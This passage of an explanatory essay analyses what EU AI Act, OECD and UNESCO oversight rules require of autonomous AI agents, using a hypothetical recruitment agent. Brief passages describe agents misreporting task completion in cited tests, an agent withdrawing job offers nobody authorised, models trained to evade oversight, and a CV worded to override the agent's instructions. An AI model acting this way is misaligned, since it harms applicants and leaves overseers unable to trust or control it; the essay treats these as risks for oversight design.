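# What human-centric AI requires once systems act as autonomous agents

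## The instruments and the systems they now meet

Human-centric AI is AI whose purpose and limits come from people's interests, rights and dignity. This is an aim that engineers cannot measure the way they measure speed or error rate, so most of its practical content comes from two related ideas, human agency and human oversight. Human agency is a person's ability to make their own informed choices and act on them. It matters as much for people a system merely affects as for those who use or oversee it. Human oversight means that people monitor a system in use and can intervene, override it or stop it.

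Public bodies set out these ideas in four texts between 2019 and 2024. Companies now deploy AI agents, which pursue a goal by planning and taking actions through software tools, without a person approving each step. The question of what these older texts require anyone to do about agents is only partly legal, because only one of the four is law.

### Four texts and their legal force

The earliest is the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which a panel of outside experts, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, presented on 8 April 2019. The guidelines list seven requirements for trustworthy AI, starting with human agency and oversight. Compliance is voluntary. In July 2020 the group added a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers.

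The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) six weeks after the guidelines. It revised the recommendation in November 2023 and again in May 2024, when it counted 47 adherents, including the EU. OECD recommendations have no legal force, but they are political commitments that adherents are expected to do their best to act on.

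UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) comes from a body with a wider membership. The General Conference of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted it on 23 November 2021. It recommends that member states apply it "on a voluntary basis", through legislation if needed, and also offers ethical guidance to companies.

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is a regulation, so it binds companies and public bodies directly. Its most detailed duties apply to high-risk AI systems, meaning those in one of the uses or product categories that the Act lists. These duties include human oversight, which Article 14 covers.

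But not all of the Act's rules apply yet. The high-risk rules for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. That July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were running late, which had made compliance a heavier burden than expected. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (European Commission, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). Until December 2027, therefore, Article 14 creates no enforceable duty for any of the listed uses. Other law fills some of the gap. For recruitment agents, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points to Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, on automated decisions about people.

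### How an agent works

Most agents run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it. On its own, the model only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software treats some of its output as instructions and carries them out.

In one turn of the cycle, a person sets a goal, such as filling a night-supervisor post by the end of the month. The model drafts a plan to find applicants with the right licence, check their references and book interviews. It then makes a tool call, a short structured request that ordinary software executes, in this case to search the applicant database. The results come back to the model as text, and perhaps half the files give no expiry date for the licence. So the model revises the plan and makes its next tool call to the email system, to ask those applicants for the date. Several people have now received a message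 that nobody at the company wrote or read before it was sent.

Nannini and colleagues distinguish an agent from a language model on its own by the agent's use of tool calls. An agent uses these calls to change things outside itself, such as by sending emails, executing transactions or editing databases. A long-horizon task consists of many such steps over hours, days or longer, and each step depends on the results of earlier ones. The agent may pass part of the work to a subagent, which runs its own cycle and reports back. The delegation chain is the whole sequence from the person who set the task, through agents and subagents, to the action at the end.

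An OECD blog post, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, reserves "agentic AI" for systems of several coordinated agents that divide up tasks and work for long periods with minimal supervision. It calls a single unit an "AI agent". The AI Act doesn't make this distinction and, as Nannini and colleagues note, doesn't define "agent", because its drafters chose to regulate AI systems in general, whatever their architecture.

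In April 2026 Nannini and colleagues described companies deploying AI agents at scale, for work ranging from customer service and recruitment to clinical decision support and the management of critical infrastructure. The OECD blog post cites survey data from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for software developers, in which nearly half of respondents used agents or planned to, though the post warns against confusing adoption with maturity.

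### A recruitment agent

A single case makes the legal and practical problems easier to see. Suppose a software company sells a recruitment agent to a large employer in the EU, and the agent handles 40,000 applications a month. One subagent reads and scores CVs, another, run by an outside firm, checks references, and a third schedules interviews. The main agent combines their results, decides who goes forward, and sends the rejections without human approval. Three members of the employer's staff oversee the process. They can read the agent's records, reverse a decision and switch the agent off.

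Article 3 of the Act, in the European Commission's edition, defines two of the parties. A provider, here the software company, develops an AI system or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer, here the employer, uses a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The three staff are overseers, and the applicants are affected persons, because the system acts on them even though they may never use it or know that it exists. Article 3 defines neither role. The OECD text comes closer to covering the applicants, since its "stakeholders" include everyone whom an AI system affects, directly or indirectly.

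These roles can change. An employer might buy a general office agent instead of the specialist product and use it to screen applicants. If that agent was not high-risk before, the employer has changed its intended purpose and may take on the provider's duties, according to the Commission's draft guidelines. The seller of the office agent may also have those duties. If its manuals and marketing present the agent as suitable for almost any task and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose. The role of the outside firm with the reference checker is less clear, and in May 2026 the Commission was still preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility is divided along the supply chain.

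Recruitment is a high-risk use because the Act lists it as one in Annex III. Point 4(a), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, specifically those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. Legislators included these systems because they may have "an appreciable impact on future career prospects" and on livelihoods and workers' rights, according to a passage quoted by the legal-services company Legal Nodes. The European Commission's *Employment* page adds that such systems may repeat old patterns of discrimination in new decisions.

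The worked examples also on that page classify the agent's parts differently. A tool that scores or ranks CVs is high-risk, even if recruiters can overrule it. A tool that only files CVs in a searchable database is exempt because the task is narrow and procedural, and a tool that only schedules interviews is exempt too. Reference checking could be exempt or high-risk, depending largely on whether the outside firm's subagent returns a fact or a grade. The Commission exempts a tool that checks a professional accreditation and reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed", but a background check that produces a risk score is high-risk and cannot be exempt, because it profiles people.

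A company probably could not avoid the high-risk classification by splitting its agent into small pieces and calling each one procedural. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines cover linked agentic systems whose coordinated actions serve a high-risk purpose, and selecting people is plainly one. *Employment Spotlight*, from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, warns employers that human involvement alone does not change the classification. Both readings rest on a draft, and even the final guidelines will not bind the courts.

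### Where oversight comes under strain

The 2019 guidelines name three arrangements for human oversight, and all three are possible here. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it takes effect, so one of the three staff would read and release every rejection. With a human on the loop, the staff watch the system run and step in when something looks wrong. A human in command decides whether, when and for what purposes the employer uses the agent, and monitors its wider effects. A personnel director in this role might let the agent schedule interviews but not reject anyone. An employer can combine these arrangements, and a careful employer probably would.

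The volume of applications makes it hard for people to approve every action. Three people each working 160 hours a month would have about 43 seconds for each of 40,000 applications, if they did nothing else. In practice, the staff will fall back on sampled review, in which people examine only some of a system's actions, usually after those actions have taken effect. Applicants outside the sample get no human review, even if the employer has promised it in its policy. Applications in the sample may also get little scrutiny. In the Commission's background-check example, human review is formally part of the process, but the system's output still largely determines who advances.

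Speed is a separate problem that more staff would not automatically solve. If applications arrive evenly around the clock, the agent handles about 55 an hour. Suppose it begins to misread a certain foreign diploma at six on a Friday evening. By the time the staff return at nine on Monday, it has processed about 3,500 applications and may have emailed a rejection to every applicant with that diploma. The staff can apologise and reopen the files, but they cannot unsend the emails, and some of those applicants will have taken other jobs.

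A long chain of agents also makes mistakes harder to find. Suppose the CV reader mistakes a year of parental leave for a dismissal. The main agent passes this to the reference checker to look into, and the outside firm's subagent asks a former employer about the "dismissal". The puzzled employer gives a non-committal reply, which the subagent reports as a weak reference, and the main agent rejects the applicant. Each step was a sensible response to the one before it, so an overseer who opens the file afterwards sees a poor reference and a reasonable decision. To discover the mistake, they would have to trace the work back through two subagents, one of which belongs to another company that may not share its records. It is also unclear who should count as having made the decision.

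People who accept these facts still disagree about what follows from them. Some hold that the existing principles already cover agents, because they set aims and responsibilities that apply whatever the technology, and an agent fully fits the Act's definition of an AI system. Others answer that the principles were written for tools and rest on the unstated assumption that a person uses a system, sees its output and then decides what to do with it. A more practical group would have people control an agent's goals and limits rather than its actions, by setting before it starts what it is for, what it may not touch and when it must stop and ask. Still others think that some autonomy should not be granted at all, and that where nobody can meaningfully oversee an agent's rejections, a person should make them.

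## What the EU, OECD and UNESCO texts require

All four positions appeal to the same few clauses. The usual phrase for their subject, "human agency and oversight", covers three separate matters: whose interests an AI system must serve, whose choices the rules protect, and who supervises the system. A company can supervise its system well and still give the people affected no say. For each clause, it helps to ask who must do what, for whose benefit, and what would count as failing to do it.

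### Whose interests count

Recital 27 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers all three matters in one sentence. Summarising the 2019 guidelines, it says human agency and oversight means that people develop and use AI "as a tool that serves people", that respects dignity and personal autonomy, and that humans can appropriately control and oversee. The sentence does not specify whether the people served, the people whose autonomy is respected and the people in control are the same. They usually are when someone uses a spelling checker. The recruitment agent, however, serves the employer and mainly affects the applicants' autonomy, while three members of staff control it.

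Recital 6 states more broadly that AI should be a "human-centric technology" and a tool for people, with human well-being as the ultimate aim. Recitals give the legislature's reasons. As the reference page *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains, they do not bind on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles. Recital 6 might therefore decide a close case, and lawyers can still argue over whether "tool" describes AI or sets a requirement for it.

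The 2019 guidelines are more specific about what to do. Pratesi and Siebert's *Human Agency and Oversight*, a close adaptation of the guidelines, calls for an assessment before development begins if a system could harm fundamental rights. The assessment should cover whether the risks can be reduced or justified as necessary in a democratic society. Outsiders should also have a way to report possible violations. A software company that wrote its assessment after the first sale would fall short. So would one that took feedback only from the employers who buy its agent, because the people with the most to complain about are not its customers.

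Under OECD principle 1.2(a), "AI actors" should respect human rights throughout an AI system's life, including individual autonomy and internationally recognised labour rights. The OECD defines AI actors as those with an active role in that life, such as the companies that build, deploy or operate the system. Applicants have no such role, so the principle protects them but gives them no responsibilities.

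Article 14(2) of the AI Act makes the aim binding. Human oversight of a high-risk system must aim to prevent or minimise risks to anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights, whether the system is used as intended or misused in reasonably foreseeable ways. If the employer's three overseers looked only for good candidates whom the agent had missed, they would be protecting the employer's interests and would not meet this requirement.

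### What the provider must build

The rest of Article 14 concerns supervision, and its duties fall mostly on the provider. The July 2026 amendments postponed the article but apparently did not reword it. The European Commission's consolidated text marks new and amended passages, and its page for the article, *Article 14*, shows none.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The software company would not meet this requirement if its agent reported only a monthly total of rejections, because nobody could oversee the agent during the month. The paragraph requires only that oversight be possible, so the system does not fail merely because an employer's staff go home on Friday evening and leave it running.

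Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of ...". The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, identify measures that are appropriate for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Suppose the software company sells the agent to process 40,000 applications a month and writes in the manual that staff should read every rejection. It knows that a team of three cannot do this, so it has probably not identified an appropriate measure.

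Article 14(3) is difficult to apply to agents because it requires oversight "commensurate" with a system's autonomy. Recital 12 describes autonomy as some independence from human involvement and an ability to operate without human intervention. Paragraph 3 therefore calls for stronger oversight of the systems that people are least involved in running, without specifying how much stronger. The 2019 guidelines allow more testing and stricter governance to compensate for a human's limited ability to oversee a system, other things being equal, a principle that Pratesi and Siebert restate. Under the guidelines, a provider whose agent acts too fast to supervise could make a respectable case that it had tested the agent more heavily instead. That case looks weaker under Article 14, because testing does not replace oversight measures, which must also increase with autonomy.

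Such measures can include technical limits as well as monitoring by a person. *Recital 73*, which explains Article 14 and is reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself", where appropriate. For the recruitment agent, one such constraint might be a cap of 100 rejection emails an hour, enforced by ordinary software outside the language model. The recital also calls for the system to respond to its human operator.

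Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider has to supply the system in a form that lets them:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. If the agent starts to misread one foreign diploma, a screen that shows files one at a time will hide the pattern;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny;
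- interpret its output correctly, which nobody can do with a score of 62 and no account of what the number measures;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last two abilities are harder to provide for an agent than for a program that only gives advice. An overseer can reverse the output by changing an applicant's status from "rejected" back to "under review", but the email has already gone. Article 14 also doesn't explain what counts as a safe state when a system is stopped. On any sensible reading, the recruitment agent has not reached one if the main agent halts while the outside firm's subagent keeps writing to former employers. A working stop procedure would have to stop the subagents too, cancel queued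 emails, and give staff a list of half-finished cases.

### What the deployer must do

All five items are abilities, so an overseer who has them but never uses them does not breach Article 14. Pratesi and Siebert relay a similar criticism from Holistic AI, a company that publishes on the Act. The company argues that the article gives little detail on overseers' responsibilities. Overseers could even argue that the article does not regulate them, and so shift the blame to the designers.

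The European Commission's *Article 26* fills part of this gap with duties for the deployer. Paragraph 2 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A lack of authority is easy to spot. The three staff would lack it, for example, if they needed a director's signature to reverse a rejection. Inadequate support is much harder to define. Three people with 43 seconds per application seem badly under-supported, but Article 26 sets no minimum for staffing or for the share of cases to check, and paragraph 3 leaves the employer free to organise its own resources.

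How much oversight is enough therefore depends heavily on the provider's instructions, which paragraph 1 obliges the employer to follow. Three overseers are plainly too few if the software company's manual requires a person to review individual rejections, but they may be plenty if it requires only a weekly sample. The provider has a commercial reason to require little oversight, and the main legal check on this is the word "commensurate" in Article 14.

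Paragraph 5 requires the employer to monitor the agent as the instructions describe. Once the employer has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may present a risk of the kind the Act defines, it must suspend the use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale. In the misread diploma case, the duty to suspend and inform would begin at about nine on Monday, when the staff see the rejections. If the staff noticed the pattern and let the agent keep running while the software company prepared a fix, the employer would be in breach. Whether it is also in breach for the previous 63 hours depends on whether the instructions required weekend monitoring.

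The employer must also keep the agent's automatic logs for at least six months, but only the logs under its control. This limit can leave gaps in the record of a delegation chain. In the case of the parental leave misread as a dismissal, the employer could comply fully with paragraph 6 and still lack the outside firm's logs.

The OECD's equivalent provisions are shorter and apply to every AI system, including the many that the AI Act does not class as high-risk. Principle 1.2(b) calls on AI actors to provide safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight", which should also address misuse and uses outside the intended purpose. Principle 1.4(b) calls for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. An employer that could switch its agent off but could not get it repaired, or could not retire it without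 losing its hiring records, would fall short of 1.4(b). The OECD added the wording of 1.4(b) in 2024. Its background note refers to override "by human interaction", but the principle omits that phrase, so an automatic cut-off would seem to satisfy it as written.

### Where a person must make the decision

None of the duties described so far requires a person to approve an action before it takes effect. Article 14 contains one such rule, in paragraph 5, for remote biometric identification, such as identifying a face in a crowd by comparing it with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

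This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, yet authorities in these fields are among the most likely users of the technology. Article 26(10) partly fills this gap. When police use biometric identification after the event, for example on stored footage, they may not rely solely on the system's output to make a decision with adverse legal effects on a person.

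Article 14 has a human-in-the-loop rule for biometric identification but no matching rule for recruitment, which is in the same annex. A lawyer for the employer would infer from this omission that the agent may send rejections without approval. The inference is strong, though a regulator could still argue that "commensurate" oversight requires approval in an especially risky deployment. The 2019 guidelines support the employer's side, stating that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable".

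The UNESCO text is more demanding. Paragraph 26 recommends that "final human determination should apply" to decisions whose impact is irreversible or difficult to reverse, and to decisions that may involve life and death. A mistaken rejection is hard to undo once the employer has filled the post, so on a natural reading the agent's rejections that no human approved go against paragraph 26. The employer could reply that the applicant can apply for the next vacancy. Paragraph 26 doesn't specify how difficult a decision must be to reverse, or who should judge this.

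Paragraph 36 then covers ceding control in general. People may choose to rely on AI systems because they work well, but "the decision to cede control in limited contexts remains that of humans". As a rule, people should not cede life and death decisions to AI systems. This still allows a good deal of delegation. For example, an employer that decides to let its agent schedule interviews has ceded control in a limited context. An open-ended grant, such as telling an agent to manage staffing as it sees fit, would not meet the paragraph's standard. Nor would an agent taking control that nobody ceded, as when an agent with a deadline to fill a post starts withdrawing offers from slow candidates to speed things up.

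UNESCO's Recommendation makes the strongest demand for a human decision, but it does not bind companies. The EU AI Act's article on oversight is binding, but limits that demand to biometrics. UNESCO's phrase "as a rule" also allows exceptions, and the Recommendation does not list any.

### What the affected person can demand

The 2019 guidelines treat human agency mainly as something that users have. PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight* reproduces the opening of their first requirement, which begins with "human autonomy and decision-making" in general but refers in its second sentence to supporting "the user's agency". Users should get enough knowledge and tools to understand a system, interact with it to a satisfactory degree and, where possible, challenge it. The system should not manipulate or deceive them. These provisions would help the employer's recruiter more than an applicant,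 who is not a user of the agent in any ordinary sense.

The self-assessment checklist that followed in 2020 has 19 questions on agency and oversight. According to Pratesi and Siebert, they cover systems that guide or influence people's decisions, what people expect from systems that act like humans, and the effects of AI on affection, trust and dependence. A careful company could learn something from answering them, but the checklist is voluntary and companies assess their own answers. Leaving all 19 questions blank would breach no law.

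The guidelines' most useful passage for the applicant describes a right that already existed in binding law, under Article 22 of the GDPR. It says that the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing is key to user autonomy when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. According to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Agency*, the right has limited exceptions, and an organisation that relies on them must provide safeguards, including a right to obtain human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision.

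Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the duty falls on the data controller, in this case the employer. If the recruitment agent rejects people with no human involvement, the employer needs an exception to rely on, and even then it must give rejected applicants a way to reach a person who can reconsider the decision. A no-reply email address would not meet this requirement, nor would a member of staff who could explain the decision but not change it. Because the article covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, the employer can try to avoid it by adding a token human step. However, the EU's Court of Justice has held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that an automated score can itself count as the decision.

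The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final text of the July amendments to the AI Act, does not change the right concerning solely automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR. It amends three regulations, and the GDPR is not among them. Recital 10 of the AI Act also confirms that people keep their rights concerning such decisions. The Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in a separate bill on data law in November 2025, recasting the right as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are lawful.

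The AI Act adds two rights to information. Article 26(11) requires the employer to tell applicants when a high-risk system makes decisions about them or helps make those decisions. Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at the workplace. An outside applicant is not yet a worker there, so she would probably have to rely on Article 26(11).

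The European Commission's *Article 86* gives affected persons a right to an explanation. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system in one of the listed uses, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then require clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A statement such as "Our system found other candidates more suitable" would explain neither.

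The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Decoded* that the right does not cover safety components in critical infrastructure such as water, gas and electricity supply, and that anyone with grounds to think someone has infringed the Act can also complain to a market surveillance authority. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That is a reasonable account of what an explanation is for, but the article itself gives no right to challenge a decision. An applicant who learned that the agent had mistaken her parental leave for a dismissal would need Article 22 or discrimination law to act on it.

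Under paragraph 38 of the UNESCO text, people should know when a decision rests on an algorithm, be able to get the reasons if it affects their rights and freedoms, and be able to make submissions to a designated staff member who can review and correct it. This provides for contact between the applicant and the overseer more explicitly than anything in the AI Act. OECD principle 1.3 is more limited, recommending only that AI actors provide information that enables people adversely affected by a system to challenge its output.

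### Who answers for the result

Besides the duties on supervision and choice, the OECD and UNESCO texts require somebody to be answerable for an AI system. Under OECD principle 1.5, AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of their systems, according to their roles and the context. They should make datasets, processes and decisions traceable enough for others to analyse outputs and get answers to inquiries. They should also manage risks together with their suppliers and users. If the employer and the outside reference firm each told the applicant to ask the other, both would be failing in this duty.

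Under the OECD's definitions, AI actors are a subset of stakeholders, and stakeholders are organisations and individuals. The main agent therefore cannot be the accountable party, even if it chose what to ask the reference checker.

UNESCO makes the same point more directly and addresses it to governments. Paragraph 35 asks member states to ensure that a physical person or an existing legal entity can be held ethically and legally responsible at every stage of an AI system's life. A government could not meet this duty by creating a new kind of legal person for an agent, because the entity must already exist and paragraph 68 says states should not give AI systems legal personality. A state can fail in this duty by leaving a gap in its liability law, so that a wrongly rejected applicant has nobody to hold responsible.

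Paragraph 35 also extends human oversight to include "inclusive public oversight", and paragraph 43 calls for audits, impact assessments and protection for whistle-blowers. On this account, the three staff at their screens provide only part of the oversight. A whistle-blower at the software company who reported that the agent misread foreign diplomas would also contribute to it.

### Full powers for the overseer, none for the applicant

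Suppose the high-risk rules already apply and both companies fully comply with Articles 14 and 26. The three overseers are well trained. Their screens show trends as well as single files, they can reverse any rejection without asking a manager, and their stop button halts every subagent. They review one application in twenty, as the manual prescribes, which comes to 2,000 files a month. They have about 14 minutes for each file, which is enough to do the work properly.

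An applicant with a foreign diploma receives a rejection at two on Saturday morning. The employer has told her, as it must, that a high-risk AI system takes part in the selection. There is a 95 per cent chance that none of the three human overseers will open her file, though any of them could reverse the decision in seconds. Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act entitle her to the notice, but they don't let her ask for a review or oblige an overseer to read what she writes. An explanation under Article 86 would tell her more without changing the result. Only Article 22 of the GDPR, a separate law, gives her a way to contest the decision. An employer that leaves the GDPR to its privacy lawyers and Article 14 to its engineers may never connect the two.

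Conversely, an employer could run an appeals office that reopens every file on request, while nobody in the company can stop the agent or see what it is doing. The office would give real choices to applicants who complained, but would not protect those who never suspected an error.

DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a comment from a US nonprofit concerned with technology and human dignity, raises the same problem about a more recent text. On 16 November 2026 the European Commission's scientific advisers and its ethics group jointly called for the protection of human agency and for meaningful human oversight. DG Humana asks whose agency this is, and imagines a housing clerk who oversees a tool that ranks applicants. She may change any placement, but she has only forty minutes for two hundred names, or twelve seconds each, and cannot see what the ranking left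 out. The applicants have no way to reach her. The example is invented and is not evidence of how often such arrangements occur, but it shows that an overseer's powers can be nominal, so that a promise of human agency might benefit neither the clerk nor the applicant.

### When the duties apply

Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which contain the classification rules, Article 14 and Article 26, apply from the postponed dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the additional requirements for agents classed as high-risk apply from the same dates.

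Many high-risk systems will stay exempt for longer, because the amended Article 111 excludes any system already on the market when the rules start to apply, until its design changes significantly. According to recital 39 of the European Union's amending text, one unit sold in time is enough to exempt later copies of the same type and model. An employer that buys the recruitment agent in 2028 might therefore have no Article 14 duties for it, if the software company put the product on the market by November 2027 and has not significantly changed its design since. Companies that sell agents tend to replace the underlying language model often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether a new model counts as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

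The right in Article 86 has applied since the Act's general date of 2 August 2026, because the postponement does not cover Chapter IX. But the right exists only against deployers of high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not yet apply. The amended Article 111 probably also exempts systems already on the market. An applicant who invoked Article 86 in December 2026 might therefore have little legal basis for her claim, even though the article itself applies.

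One duty toward overseers already applies, though the amendments weakened it. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they must take measures to help staff develop that understanding, which a company could do with a modest training course.

The table lists the separate duties and their legal force. "High-risk dates" means the two postponed dates, subject to the exemption for older systems.

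| Duty | Who owes it | Where it appears | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess effects on fundamental rights before development | Developers | 2019 guidelines | No |
| Design the system so that people can oversee it in use, in proportion to its risks and autonomy | Provider | AI Act, Article 14(1)–(3); more loosely, OECD 1.2 | AI Act: from the high-risk dates. OECD: no |
| Enable overseers to understand, interpret, override and stop the system | Provider | AI Act, Article 14(4); in part, OECD 1.4 | AI Act: from the high-risk dates. OECD: no |
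| Have two people confirm a remote biometric match before acting on it | Deployer, through measures the provider builds or specifies | AI Act, Article 14(5) | From 2 December 2027, with exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities |
| Appoint overseers with competence, training, authority and support | Deployer | AI Act, Article 26(2) | From the high-risk dates |
| Monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a risk, and report | Deployer | AI Act, Article 26(5) | From the high-risk dates |
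| Keep records that allow others to trace a decision | Deployer; AI actors generally | AI Act, Article 26(6); OECD 1.5; UNESCO 43 | AI Act: from the high-risk dates. Others: no |
| Tell people that the system takes part in decisions about them | Deployer | AI Act, Article 26(11); UNESCO 38 | AI Act: from 2 December 2027. UNESCO: no |
| Explain an individual decision | Deployer | AI Act, Article 86; UNESCO 38 | AI Act: since 2 August 2026 on paper, probably of little use before 2 December 2027. UNESCO: no |
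| Let the affected person reach a human who can change the decision | Data controller; companies and public bodies | GDPR, Article 22; UNESCO 38 | GDPR: already in force, for solely automated decisions. UNESCO: no |
| Leave the final decision to a person where the effects are hard to reverse or lives are at stake | States and AI actors | UNESCO 26 and 36 | No |
| Keep responsibility with people or existing legal entities | States and AI actors | UNESCO 35, 42 and 68; in part, OECD 1.5 | No |

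## The view that existing principles already cover agents

People who think no new principle is needed start with the law's definitions. The European Commission says on its help page about agents that the AI Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are "sufficient to cover AI agents". The rules for both therefore apply to agents too. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, like the language model inside the recruitment agent. The Commission is much less sure whether the Act is enough. On the same page, it calls its regulatory thinking about agents "only preliminary" and says it may yet develop strategies for their risks.

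### Why the Act has no category for agents

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one that operates with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Nannini and colleagues found that agents fit every element of this definition. "Varying levels of autonomy" covers an agent that asks for approval before every action as well as one that runs a whole hiring round alone, and "adaptiveness" covers one that remembers earlier sessions.

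The OECD reached a similar conclusion from the research literature. Its February 2026 working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, collects the features that existing definitions of agents cite most often and maps them onto the OECD's own definition of an AI system. The accompanying post, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, suggests that policymakers could sort systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact. Under this approach, a system with more autonomy sits further along a scale but is still an AI system. The working paper is mostly descriptive. Its mapping shows that the definition fits agents, but not whether the duties attached to the definition are adequate.

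The Act deliberately does not mention agents, which Nannini and colleagues explain spares legislators from rewriting the definition whenever AI architectures change. The omission also makes practical sense because there is no agreed definition of an agent. If a legal duty depended on the word, a company could add one confirmation click to its product and argue that it no longer sold an agent. Under the Act, the click would change little because classification depends on use. The same software design is subject to the full set of high-risk duties when it screens CVs, but only to transparency duties when it summarises meeting notes.

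Legislators amended the Act in July 2026 without creating a category for agents. This is weak evidence that they considered agents covered, because they mainly wanted more time. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismisses the amendments as more cosmetic than real, although her complaint is that the Act demands too much.

### How much oversight an agent needs

The best argument for the existing principles is probably that they require more as systems become more autonomous. Nannini and colleagues apply Article 14's word "commensurate" to each action the agent takes. The provider assesses how much risk remains after other safeguards are applied. If that risk is acceptable, the agent may act and a person may review the action later. If the action is irreversible and the remaining risk to someone's rights is unacceptable, a person must be able to step in before the agent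 acts. The agent could send an interview invitation without waiting for a person, but a rejection based on a diploma it had rarely seen would wait for one of the three overseers.

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has already turned Article 14 into practical measures in a non-binding guide. One is a "forced error" mode, in which the system makes deliberate mistakes in a test environment so that the employer can see whether its overseers notice. Another is a record of what the system proposed and what the responsible person finally did. The guide leaves the choice of autonomy level to the deployer.

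AESIA's recommendations narrow that choice. For high-risk systems, it usually recommends a human in the loop, even where the volume is high. It advises against letting a system act and having people reverse its mistakes afterwards, because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to undo. For the employer in our example, having people approve 40,000 applications a month at five minutes each would take about 3,300 hours, or 21 full-time reviewers. Under the action-by-action reading, the employer might need only the three people it already has.

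The principle covers the agent, but an employer who asks how many overseers to hire can still get answers that differ by a factor of seven. AESIA's examples, an insulin pump and a system for granting aid to families, don't help much because both systems propose something and wait for a doctor or an official.

### The recruitment agent's path to compliance

Nannini and colleagues' twelve-step compliance path for providers is the most detailed attempt to show that existing law can govern agents. They consider the provider's foundational task to be listing every external action the agent can take, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For the recruitment agent, the software company would list reading CVs, changing an applicant's status, booking interviews, sending rejections and writing to former employers.

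The last item covers people whom a narrower assessment could miss, such as a former manager who receives a reference request and may not realise that software wrote it. This part of the path already matters because the Act's transparency rules for systems that interact with people, in Article 50, have applied since August 2026, well before the high-risk rules start.

The company must also work out how many AI systems it has. A main agent with three subagents could count as one system or as many as four, depending on whether the subagents are on the market separately. The CV reader and the scheduler are internal parts. If the outside firm sells its reference checker separately, the checker is probably a second system, which needs its own assessment. Classifying the main agent is easier because selecting applicants is a listed high-risk use.

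The design of oversight centres on what Nannini and colleagues call the automation boundary, the line between actions the agent takes alone and actions a person must confirm. They expect the European standards to require that deployers can move this line, because a level of autonomy that is acceptable in one company may be reckless in another. They also propose that when a person holds an action for review, the agent should suspend only the steps that depend on it. The overseers could then hold a doubtful rejection without stopping 200 unrelated interviews.

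The boundary has to be enforced outside the language model. The model may fail to follow an instruction such as "do not reject anyone without approval", or a cleverly worded CV may override it. Training can make this worse if it rewarded the model for evading oversight. A safer design gives the scheduling subagent access to calendars but not to the function that sends rejections.

The company needs logs that let someone reconstruct a decision, including the tools the agent called, the data it retrieved, its reasons and the result. In the parental leave case, the log would have to show the CV reader passing on the word "dismissal". The agent's own account is not enough. Nannini and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks when the state of the system showed they had not. In April 2026 they judged that none of the common agent frameworks produced an audit trail that met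 the Act's logging requirements.

The company then assesses its own compliance, since biometric systems are the only listed use that needs an outside assessor. The path is workable in principle, but for the recruitment agent it relies on the seller to draw the boundary honestly and to admit when its logs are poor.

### When the agent changes after the assessment

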